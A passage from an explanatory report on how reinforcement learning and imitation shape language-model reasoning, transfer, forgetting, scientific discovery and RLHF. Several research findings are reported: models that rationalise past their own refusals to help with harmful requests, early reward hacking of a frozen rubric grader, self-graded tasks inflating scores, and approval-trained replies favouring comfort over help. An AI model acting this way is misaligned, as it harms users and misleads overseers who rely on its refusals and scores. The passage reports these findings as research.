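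The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, so the models trained by imitation were again copying reasoning produced by reinforcement learning. The comparison is also weaker because a Llama model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of the Sokoban puzzles it had trained on, which suggests that the run went badly. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the cause of the gap in the training data, and filters the examples for vision-language models to narrow it. The slogan therefore underrates imitation, at least when the examples are good.

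### Transfer and forgetting

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether gains in mathematics transfer to other subjects. They tested over 20 open models with strong mathematics scores on other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and programming, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. The gains carried over in some models but not in others. Lin and colleagues report that the models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning improved on both kinds of task, while the fine-tuned models often got worse on tasks that need little reasoning.

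Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, think short training accounts for much of the pattern of large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions from a reasoning model, and saw this pattern after one pass through the data. Over eight passes, however, scores on several tests outside mathematics fell, recovered, and ended above the base model's. The score for graduate-level science rose from the base model's 44.1% to 63.3%, and the score for programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%.

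Repeating a small set of problems worked better than seeing more problems once. Eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science test, while one pass through 20,000 problems, with the same number of updates, gave 46.8%. Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, and imitation did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't conclude that imitation is better in general, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. The solutions came from Qwen3-32B, and solutions from DeepSeek-R1 worked about as well, so some of the imitated behaviour probably began in reinforcement learning here too.

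There is better evidence that reinforcement learning helps a model keep the abilities it already has. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when a model learns a new task. In Lin and colleagues' summary, this is because the model learns from its own attempts and so stays closer to its starting behaviour. For example, if a model already completes a task half of the time, keeping only its correct attempts moves it 1 bit from where it started, by the Kullback–Leibler measure introduced earlier. If it learns instead to give one particular human answer, which it would have written once in a million tries, it moves about 20 bits on the same prompt. The larger change is more likely to disrupt its other abilities.

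Staying close to the starting model only partly explains transfer. When Lin and colleagues penalised a model for drifting from its starting point during fine-tuning, it coped better with renamed moves, but varying the prompts helped more. Ren and colleagues also point out that many comparisons mainly measure whether a model keeps old abilities, not whether it gains new ones. A model that could already follow instructions can seem to generalise poorly after mathematics training simply because it forgot some of that skill.

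### Gains by field

The clearest measurements of transfer come from training one model on one field at a time. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built GURU, a set of 92,000 problems in six fields, each with its own verifier. They ran GRPO on the base model Qwen2.5-7B six times, with 3,000 problems from a single field each time, and once more with all 18,000. "Simulation" means working out a program's output or input without running it, and "tables" means answering questions about tabular data. The figures are gains over the base model in percentage points:

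| Training field | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
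| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

Training on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 17.0 points and the other five scores by an average of 2.7. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training on other fields, while scores in logic, simulation and tables rose mostly after training on the same field. In the zebra puzzle, one of the logic tests, the model works out from clues who lives in which house and what each person owns. Training on logic raised the base model's score on this test from 4.1% to 42.2%, while training on mathematics, code, science or tables left it unchanged.

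Science training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the base model had seen so much mathematics in pretraining that almost any reinforcement learning brings out what it learned. This fits the earlier finding that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random rewards. It also seems unlikely that a model learns as much mathematics from science questions as from mathematics problems. Mathematics training had much less to bring out in fields the model had seen little of in pretraining.

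The small differences in the table warrant some caution because each test used at most 200 problems. The 1.5-point gain in simulation after mathematics training, for example, amounts to three problems. The pattern was very similar in the 32-billion-parameter model, which makes the large differences more convincing.

The choice of mathematics problems also affects how much other abilities improve. In a separate run, the model scored 82.3% on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. Training mostly on hard problems gave 73.1%, close to the base model's 72.6%, although it gave better results on competition mathematics. A developer who selects problems to get the highest mathematics score may therefore lose much of the improvement in other abilities.

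Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Breaking Barriers*. They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or a mixture of other subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics tests and lost 1.8 on everything else. Its programming improved, so the loss came from knowledge-heavy tests in subjects such as medicine, law and finance. They argue that this is because mathematics and programming share a structured way of reasoning, in which each step follows fixed rules, while legal questions require looser reasoning.

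They also compared 18 released models with the versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.2 in the others. For those trained on mathematics, code or both, the changes were:

| Field tested | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +11.1 |
| Code | +5.8 |
| Medicine, law, finance and other knowledge-heavy subjects | −0.3 |

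This second comparison is less reliable than it looks. Eight of the 18 models did worse even in their own training fields. One finance model's score on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe medical questions, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. Guessing would score far higher than that, so both scores probably reflect answers the grading program couldn't read rather than medical knowledge.

Hu and colleagues also found, oddly, that a model trained on the mixture of other subjects improved at mathematics but got worse on the knowledge-heavy tests. They suggest that looser reasoning includes the structured reasoning used in mathematics. The GURU results suggest a simpler explanation for the improvement, that nearly any training raises mathematics scores. The exam questions used in training may have had little in common with the legal and medical tests, which could explain the lower scores there.

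Both studies found that training on mathematics helps programming and does less for unfamiliar kinds of problem. Their other results differ, possibly because they started from different models. A model distilled from R1 already has most of the reasoning habits that mathematics practice would strengthen, so it has less to gain. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics instead, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. The 1.4-point gain is statistically significant, so their result shows weak transfer.

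### What carries over and what doesn't

Mathematical knowledge doesn't help with most legal questions, but habits such as checking a step, abandoning an approach that fails or persisting for longer could help with almost any problem. Ren and colleagues separated the effects of knowledge and habits by fine-tuning the same base model on solutions to Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier, which requires a lot of trial and error but no mathematics beyond arithmetic.

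| Training examples | AIME | Programming | Graduate science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same mathematics, final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Countdown, full reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Human-written mathematics of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

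Training on the Countdown examples nearly tripled the AIME score and raised the science score by 9 points. It raised scores on all three reasoning tests in the table more than training on real mathematics without the exploratory reasoning did. This is good evidence that reasoning habits can carry over to other tasks, though the training used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The model got slightly worse at following instructions, so the habits don't help everywhere.

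A model also needs enough underlying ability to make use of the habits. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger than the Qwen model but weaker at reasoning, hardly improved at mathematics after the same Countdown training. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, learned to write long responses after training on the mathematics examples but gained little accuracy.

Persistence can also make models less safe. After training on mathematics with full reasoning, the models were more likely to help with harmful requests. They would begin with a warning, then justify answering, for example on the grounds that the request was educational. Such rationalising appeared in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests, compared with 31.0% after training on the final solutions alone and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to work around obstacles, including its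 own refusal.

Missing facts are a harder limit. If a model never learned that two drugs interact, checking its reasoning and backtracking won't supply that fact. Rewards can't supply much either, because a right-or-wrong verdict contains at most one bit of information. The answer checks on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could therefore have given it at most about 660 kilobytes, which is less than the text of many medical textbooks.

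Two researchers made a similar point in a September 2026 conversation with Patel, according to Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese news summary of the conversation. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights very little, so it preserves general abilities but adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that a single-bit verdict has an advantage because it concerns only whether the attempt worked, while imitation makes the model match every token of an example, including many that don't matter.

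Perception is another limit, because reasoning about a picture doesn't help much if the model has misread it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. That fell to 86% when they had to be correct across repeated tries and close variants, so their weakness here is mainly reliability. Every question was based on one that some model had got wrong, so the 73% isn't an estimate of the share of visual errors in ordinary use.

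Reinforcement learning can improve perception if the reward depends on it. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, reinforcement learning on the image version of the game made the model better at recognising cards, while further fine-tuning made it worse. But the model was trained on a visual task with its own verifier, and mathematics problems in text would not have rewarded it for telling a six from an eight in a photograph.

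### Software and AI research

If training on mathematics can pass on mostly habits, large gains in other fields have to come from method transfer, which uses a separate verifier for each field. Answer-checking models and rubrics have already brought modest gains on exam questions and medical advice, but the strongest case outside mathematics is software.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with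 checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested in coding and optimisation.

These figures show that current training methods work very well on software. They don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning or from practice on mathematics, because METR tests finished models, which developers train directly on code. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Skills may have transferred from checkable work, or developers may have built rubrics for such tasks. Only the developers' training records would show which explanation is right.

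Part of AI research is software work with a clear score, such as making a training program run faster, so a model can practise it. Deciding which idea is worth a year of work is harder to check because it has no such score. According to Zhang Yaqi's summary, O'Neill separates research with a measurable goal from open-ended science, where nobody can state the goal in advance. His example is the decision to train models to predict the next token of ordinary text. DeepMind was then trying to reach general intelligence through games, and no existing score would have shown that next-token prediction was worth trying.

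Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, argue that training in a new field requires a steady supply of fresh tasks and environments as well as a source of rewards. A model can write tasks and grade them itself, but the tasks and grading can then change together in ways that raise the measured score without improving performance on independent tests. Software training largely avoids this problem because running the program provides an independent check.

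### Training before release or learning afterwards

Researchers disagree about whether training models on one field after another will be enough. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster asked for the most likely technical reason the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. Millidge answered that models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, while a gap remains between those environments and the real world. He thinks this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice.

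John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a related answer. He said new models impress people at first but seem less clever after a month of use, because work gets stuck wherever the model has poor judgement or can't check itself. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive. Both men were explaining how progress might stall, not predicting that it will. According to Zhang Yaqi, Schulman thinks AI may surpass the best experts at all computer-based intellectual work in three or four years.

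Patel had long argued that AI models are less useful because they can't learn on the job. Earlier in 2026, he expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. He revised that forecast in November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and a major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He still holds his older argument about learning on the job, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he calls it naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work.

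Fast progress in mathematics is weaker evidence that AI will improve quickly in fields without such a good verifier. The parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as optimising code, may well improve quickly too, and METR's results suggest that they already are. Expecting the same in every field is more speculative. That claim would be easier to defend if AI systems that are better than people at AI research could also find ways to learn without good verifiers, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

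Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed object to training a model and then freezing it. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever a model learns in advance is an approximation that it must keep correcting. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Their new company, Oak Lab, is building agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

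If they are right, neither kind of transfer would be enough, since no set of training environments could cover a particular company's habits or last week's change to its software. A new employee learns these things on the job. The argument is persuasive that learning during use would be valuable, but less persuasive that progress stops without it, because a model can read a great deal about a new workplace in its prompt without changing its parameters.

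The main technical obstacle is forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with an algorithm named continual backprop. But in O'Neill's experience, a language model starts to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates by supervised fine-tuning or distillation. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better because it changes the model little, but that also makes it a poor way to learn the facts of a new job. Millidge adds that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, so developers go back and train a new one. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has gone some way towards continuous learning with its Composer model. According to O'Neill, the company tests an updated version every five hours and releases it only if it does better on internal benchmarks, discarding it otherwise.

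## Scientific creativity

Scientists have to find good problems as well as solve them, and some of that work is much easier to check than the rest. A researcher may solve a problem that somebody else has stated, look for a better design when there is an agreed way to score it, propose a hypothesis and a way to test it, or decide which question deserves years of work. Each needs a different verifier, and some verdicts take far longer than others:

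| Kind of work | What could serve as a verifier | Time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a posed problem | An answer key, a proof checker or a past measurement | Seconds to minutes |
| Searching for a better design | A program that runs the design and scores it | Seconds to hours |
| Proposing a hypothesis or plan | A rubric or an expert, and later the experiment itself | Minutes for a rubric, often months or years for an experiment |
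| Choosing a question | Citations, expert opinion, later usefulness | Months to many decades |

### Calculations and whole projects

AI agents are now extremely good at solving theoretical physics problems that are posed to them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. In one problem, the agent has to find a paper on gravity in five dimensions, rework its equations for four dimensions, and write a program to solve them.

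GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 problems right at an average cost of $2.33. The one it missed required finding the equation that would produce a given curve. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found errors in the experts' solutions. Without web access, it got 46 right. Each agent had only one run, so a difference of one or two problems means little.

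Chandra and colleagues say that these problems don't take great originality, because known techniques suffice. They add that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory and found a good question about it. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. When asked for new problems, agents concentrate on details that physicists find dull.

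Whole research projects are much harder for agents. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks in which an agent reviews the literature, plans and carries out the work, and writes a paper. The best of the 26 set-ups tested passed 46 of 168 attempts (27%), and Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 33%. People who reviewed the agents' work attributed the failures mainly to loose reasoning and limited expert intuition, and less to missing knowledge.

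### Reinforcement learning in chemistry and physics

To see what reinforcement learning contributes, one has to compare a trained model with its own starting point, which two projects in science allow.

In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained ether0 on 640,730 chemistry problems, starting from Mistral-Small, a general model with 24 billion parameters. Training required no new laboratory work because the problems came from experiments that chemists had already done. When ether0 predicted the product of a reaction, a program compared its answer with the recorded one. When it proposed a way to make a molecule, a second model predicted what the reaction would yield, and a catalogue search checked whether the ingredients were on sale. No program can reliably calculate properties such as scent, so those problems were multiple choice,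 with the measured answer among the options.

The model ether0 first imitated 14,021 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, whose success rate was below 1% on many of the tasks. Its accuracy was often very low after this stage, but reinforcement learning raised it substantially on every task. On reaction prediction, ether0 reached 70% after 46,000 training problems. The Molecular Transformer, a specialised network, had reached 64.1% after nearly 480,000, but it never passed 30% when the researchers retrained it on ether0's smaller dataset. Some of ether0's advantage presumably came from the chemistry in its pretraining text.

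Chemistry is therefore a good example of the method working outside mathematics, but the result has limits. Training removed ether0's ability to hold an ordinary conversation. Several verifiers relied on predictions, so a molecule that scores well for solubility might not dissolve. On some open-ended tasks, ether0 learned to give answers containing undesirable chemical groups. The researchers had to filter these out and later added a reward to discourage them.

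The second project used longer tasks. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on research tasks that physicists had written, starting from GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model with 320 billion parameters. BenchFlow, which also runs *FrontierPhysics*, reports these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.3-Flash | Feynman-0 Flash | Same set-up for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FrontierPhysics* | 1.5% | 7.1% | no |
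| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks across the sciences) | 4.8% | 10.0% | no |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (general computer tasks) | 35.8% | 37.9% | no |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51.6% | 56.1% | no |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.5% | 89.8% | yes |

The two largest relative gains are the least reliable. On the first two tests, Feynman-0 Flash had three times the normal time limit, while the baseline scores came from another organisation's runs. The 7.1% also represents only four of 56 tasks. The only comparison under equal conditions shows almost no gain, though the starting model had little room to improve on that test.

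BenchFlow also ran the starting model on Terminal-Bench-Science. Feynman-0 Flash solved six tasks that the starting model did not, and five of them were outside physics. This hints that skills transferred from physics to other sciences, but six tasks are too few to measure the transfer.

### Searching for a better design

Many scientific tasks have better and worse answers but no single right one, so a pass-or-fail reward discards information about how good each answer is. *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore scores particle-physics analyses between 0 and 1. This lets a computer keep looking for improvements without knowing the best possible answer.

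Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known system for this kind of search:

1. A person supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The better programs join the pool, and the next round starts from them.

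*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a refinement to AlphaEvolve that greatly reduces spending on language model calls, which are slow and expensive. AlphaEvolve often writes a program that searches for a solution instead of writing the solution itself. Each search program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and may test millions of candidates. It is scored on the best one it finds.

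AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Across more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported gains in other fields, including 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants.

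AlphaEvolve never updates its language model, however, so it is good evidence for what a model can do with a fast evaluator, but it isn't reinforcement learning. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model on its own attempts at a single problem. In each of 50 steps, the open model gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts, most of them starting from a promising earlier solution. A run costs about $500.

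Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore weights an attempt with reward $R$ by

$$w = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]},$$

and uses $w - 1$ as its advantage, apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A large $\beta$ concentrates the weight on the best attempts. Suppose four attempts score 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. GRPO would give the best one an advantage of +0.74 and the two good ones +0.49 each. With $\beta = 20$, the best gets +2.15 and the two good ones get −0.57, so training moves away from solutions that are merely good.

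One test was a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. Split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal sets, and for each whole number $k$, count the pairs, one number from each set, whose difference is $k$. The aim is to keep the largest count as low as possible. As $n$ grows, the best achievable value of that count divided by $n$ approaches a constant, and any valid construction proves an upper bound on it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also had the model write a fast program for graphics processors, and compared their method with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training. Lower is better in both columns:

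| Method | Erdős bound | Program's running time (millionths of a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1,371 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 | not tested |
| 25,600 independent attempts | 0.380906 | 5,390 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1,161 |

On the Erdős problem, repeated sampling from the original model beat AlphaEvolve and achieved about two fifths of the total improvement on the human bound. On the programming problem, repeated sampling within this budget found nothing close to the best human program, while the full TTT-Discover method beat that program by 15%.

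How much of that came from training is less certain, because TTT-Discover also builds on earlier solutions. OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve that reuses solutions without training, reached only 0.380965 on the Erdős problem with the same number of attempts, but its prompts grew so long that many attempts ended before the model had finished. TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve's bound on another inequality. Training on one problem can narrow a model's attempts too soon, so a later method, *CURIO* (2026), adds a signal that encourages exploration.

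People still have to define the score that AlphaEvolve tries to improve. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when the score did not improve smoothly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference in setup time may depend on how precisely the problem already defined success. When the definition was imprecise, people supplied much of the scientific insight by designing the evaluator.

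### Research plans

Experiments are too slow to supply the rewards for training, so *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) derived them from published papers. A language model extracted each paper's research goal and ten things that a good plan should include. The model being trained saw only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plan against the ten items.

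The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare the original and trained models' plans for 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and gave its plans an average mark of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. They thought the trained model's plans were sounder, but more often found the original model's plans clearer and more feasible.

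Imitation did badly here. In tests with a smaller model, Claude 4 Sonnet judged how many rubric items each plan satisfied:

| Source of the plans | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| Original model | 12.0% |
| Fine-tuned on reference plans | 3.4% |
| Reference plans themselves | 24.1% |
| Best reinforcement learning run | 29.7% |

The fine-tuned model copied the style of the reference plans, even their first word, but began to ignore requirements stated in the goal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, because another language model had written the reference plans and they were often vague. Still, reinforcement learning produced better plans than the references, which faithful copying could not do. Goel and colleagues describe the training as drawing out abilities the model already had, which would make it amplification.

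Some skill also transferred between fields, and a model trained only on medical goals improved by a relative 15% on machine-learning goals. After about 120 steps, the frozen grader's scores kept rising but those given by Claude 4 Sonnet stopped improving, an early sign of reward hacking. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

A rubric taken from a paper can also penalise originality. One goal was to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. Its rubric required trial and error and varied exploration, which the goal had not mentioned, so a plan that solved the problem another way would lose marks. Experts judged 84% of the rubric items necessary, but the method works best for plans like those that already led to published papers, and the most original plans are the least likely to resemble them. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the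 experts were only predicting how well they would work.

### Learning taste from citations

In that experiment, people chose the goals. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to train a model to make that choice. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from a set of 2.1 million. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. A model called Scientific Judge read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and received a reward for picking the more cited paper.

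An answer counted in testing only if the model picked the same, correct paper with the pair in either order. These are the results for a model with 30 billion parameters:

| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| More citations, same period as the training papers | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Higher peer-review score | 76.8% | 88.5% |
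| More online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

A version trained only on computer science also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%, so part of what it learned applies across fields. Some of the improvement in small models probably came only from answering more consistently. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 5.3% before training, while guessing at random for each order would give 25%, which suggests that it usually chose by position.

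Scientists cite work that is correct and helpful, but also work that is fashionable or by somebody famous, so citations may measure popularity as well as merit. Tong and colleagues tested whether popularity explained the model's gains by using pairs linked to the same university researcher and pairs on closely matched topics. Gains of 8 to 12 points remained, so the model had learned more than which names and subjects are popular.

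The model's verdict still isn't a measure of merit, because the model isn't given any proofs, methods or data and so can't tell a true result from a false one with the same abstract. In a published example of its reasoning, it chooses a paper on a general algorithm partly because such papers stay useful for longer, which is sensible, but it also takes "citation momentum" into account. Training on citations improved its predictions of online attention as well as of reviewers' scores. This is consistent with the model having learned to predict how a research community will receive a paper. That skill is useful because good work is often well received, but it would fail on ideas that the community is slow to accept. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) looks at the taste of individual scientists instead of the community's.

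The next step was to reward a model for its own ideas. Scientific Thinker reads a recent paper and proposes several follow-up projects, which a small version of Scientific Judge compares in pairs. An idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Three leading models favored the ideas of the trained 30-billion-parameter version over those of the same model before training for 81.5% of papers. With rewards from an untrained judge, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on learning from citations. No one has tested the ideas in practice, and language models may all favor proposals that merely sound important.

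### Verdicts that take a century

In the 2026 *Grant Sanderson* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that judging a new concept can take a hundred years. His example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, tells the history in detail.

Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to degree four and wanted one for degree five. Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the answer depended on symmetry. The expression $(a+b)(c+d)$ takes only three different values however one rearranges the letters, which makes it possible to reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. The same approach to degree five would need an expression in five letters with at most four values, and Lagrange couldn't find one. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula for degree five exists.

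Évariste Galois then worked on the same question and realized that he should study the symmetries themselves. The academy rejected his papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow. About twenty years later, Joseph Liouville saw value in them, and about twenty years after that, Camille Jordan wrote something like modern group theory. In the twentieth century, physicists used group theory to predict quarks.

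A verifier that checked only whether the quintic problem was solved would have rewarded Abel but not Galois. Expert reviewers also failed to recognize the value of Galois's work, and early citations would hardly have helped. The eventual verdict came too late to use as a reward. But recognition doesn't always take so long. Sanderson points out that people could see right away that Einstein's general relativity was a good theory.

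Twenty-five Fields Medalists raised a related objection in September 2026, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. The objection applies to reinforcement learning because a proof checker rewards a proof that nobody can follow as much as one that explains a whole subject.

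One reply is that understanding often starts with a proof. Sanderson says that most research consists of being wrong, so mathematicians would find a difficult argument much easier to understand if they knew it was correct. He also expects AI to become better than most people at explaining proofs.

A broader reply is that many discoveries consist of steps that somebody can check. Patel suggests that even general relativity could be described as a link between special relativity and an existing kind of geometry, and Sanderson expects AI to find many such links because it knows so many fields. If a link solves a known problem, a verifier can confirm the solution at once. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came after their conversation, partly fits this description, though a person chose which ideas to combine.

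This reply is convincing for links that settle a stated question. It doesn't help with Lagrange, who had a promising way to look at the problem but no result to check. For such cases, Sanderson tentatively suggests rewarding compression, meaning how few concepts are needed to explain a result. The standard mathematical measure of compression, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No computer can calculate it in general, so a trainer would need a substitute, such as how much a new definition shortens the existing proofs in a Lean library.

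Faster research could also shorten the wait to learn whether a new concept is useful. Recognition of Galois's work came late partly because a few people needed time to read his notes and try out the ideas. Agents could test a new definition on thousands of open problems in a day and report how many became easier. That would quickly show how useful a concept is within mathematics, though it could not have revealed a use in particle physics before anyone had discovered the particles.

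## Socially calibrated judgement

Socially calibrated judgement means fitting what one says and does to the person, the norms of the situation and one's own uncertainty. Unlike the validity of a proof, the quality of advice depends on who is asking. Doctors need this judgement when they deliver a diagnosis, and managers when they turn down a request for promotion.

Suppose a friend wants to leave a steady job and put $60,000 of savings into a café, and the speaker thinks the café has about a one-in-five chance of lasting three years. The speaker could say plainly that the plan will probably fail, wish the friend luck, or ask how long the money would last with half the expected customers and suggest trying a market stall first. Saying "It will fail" would overstate the speaker's belief, which leaves a 20% chance of success. The best reply depends on whether the friend has already signed a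 lease, whether the friend wants advice or only support, and how much the speaker knows about cafés.

Waiting three years wouldn't show which reply was right. If the café closes, we still won't know how the friend would have taken a different reply, and one closure hardly shows whether 20% was the right estimate. Two sensible raters could also agree on every fact and still prefer different replies, because one thinks friends owe each other candour and the other thinks adults may risk their own savings. More careful rating won't remove that disagreement, since neither rater has made a mistake.

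### Approval as a verifier

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round the missing answer key with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. In the usual version, that model gives each reply a score $r$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The language model then trains to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for drifting from a reference copy. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result is

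$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a warm reply to the café plan that leaves out the risk, and 40% prefer a frank one. The warm reply's score is then higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the two replies were equally likely at first and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model gives the warm one 60% of the time, matching the raters. Developers usually set $\beta$ much lower. At 0.1, the model gives the warm reply 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters preferred it.

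RLHF therefore trains models with a weak verifier, using approval as a proxy for good judgement. The rater usually isn't the friend, decides within minutes and never hears what happened to the café. Approval is still useful for many everyday requests. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found that preference rewards improved small models' conversation, while open models trained only on mathematics lagged behind ordinary chat models. Approval becomes a poor reward when the reply people like isn't the one that helps them.

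### Sycophancy

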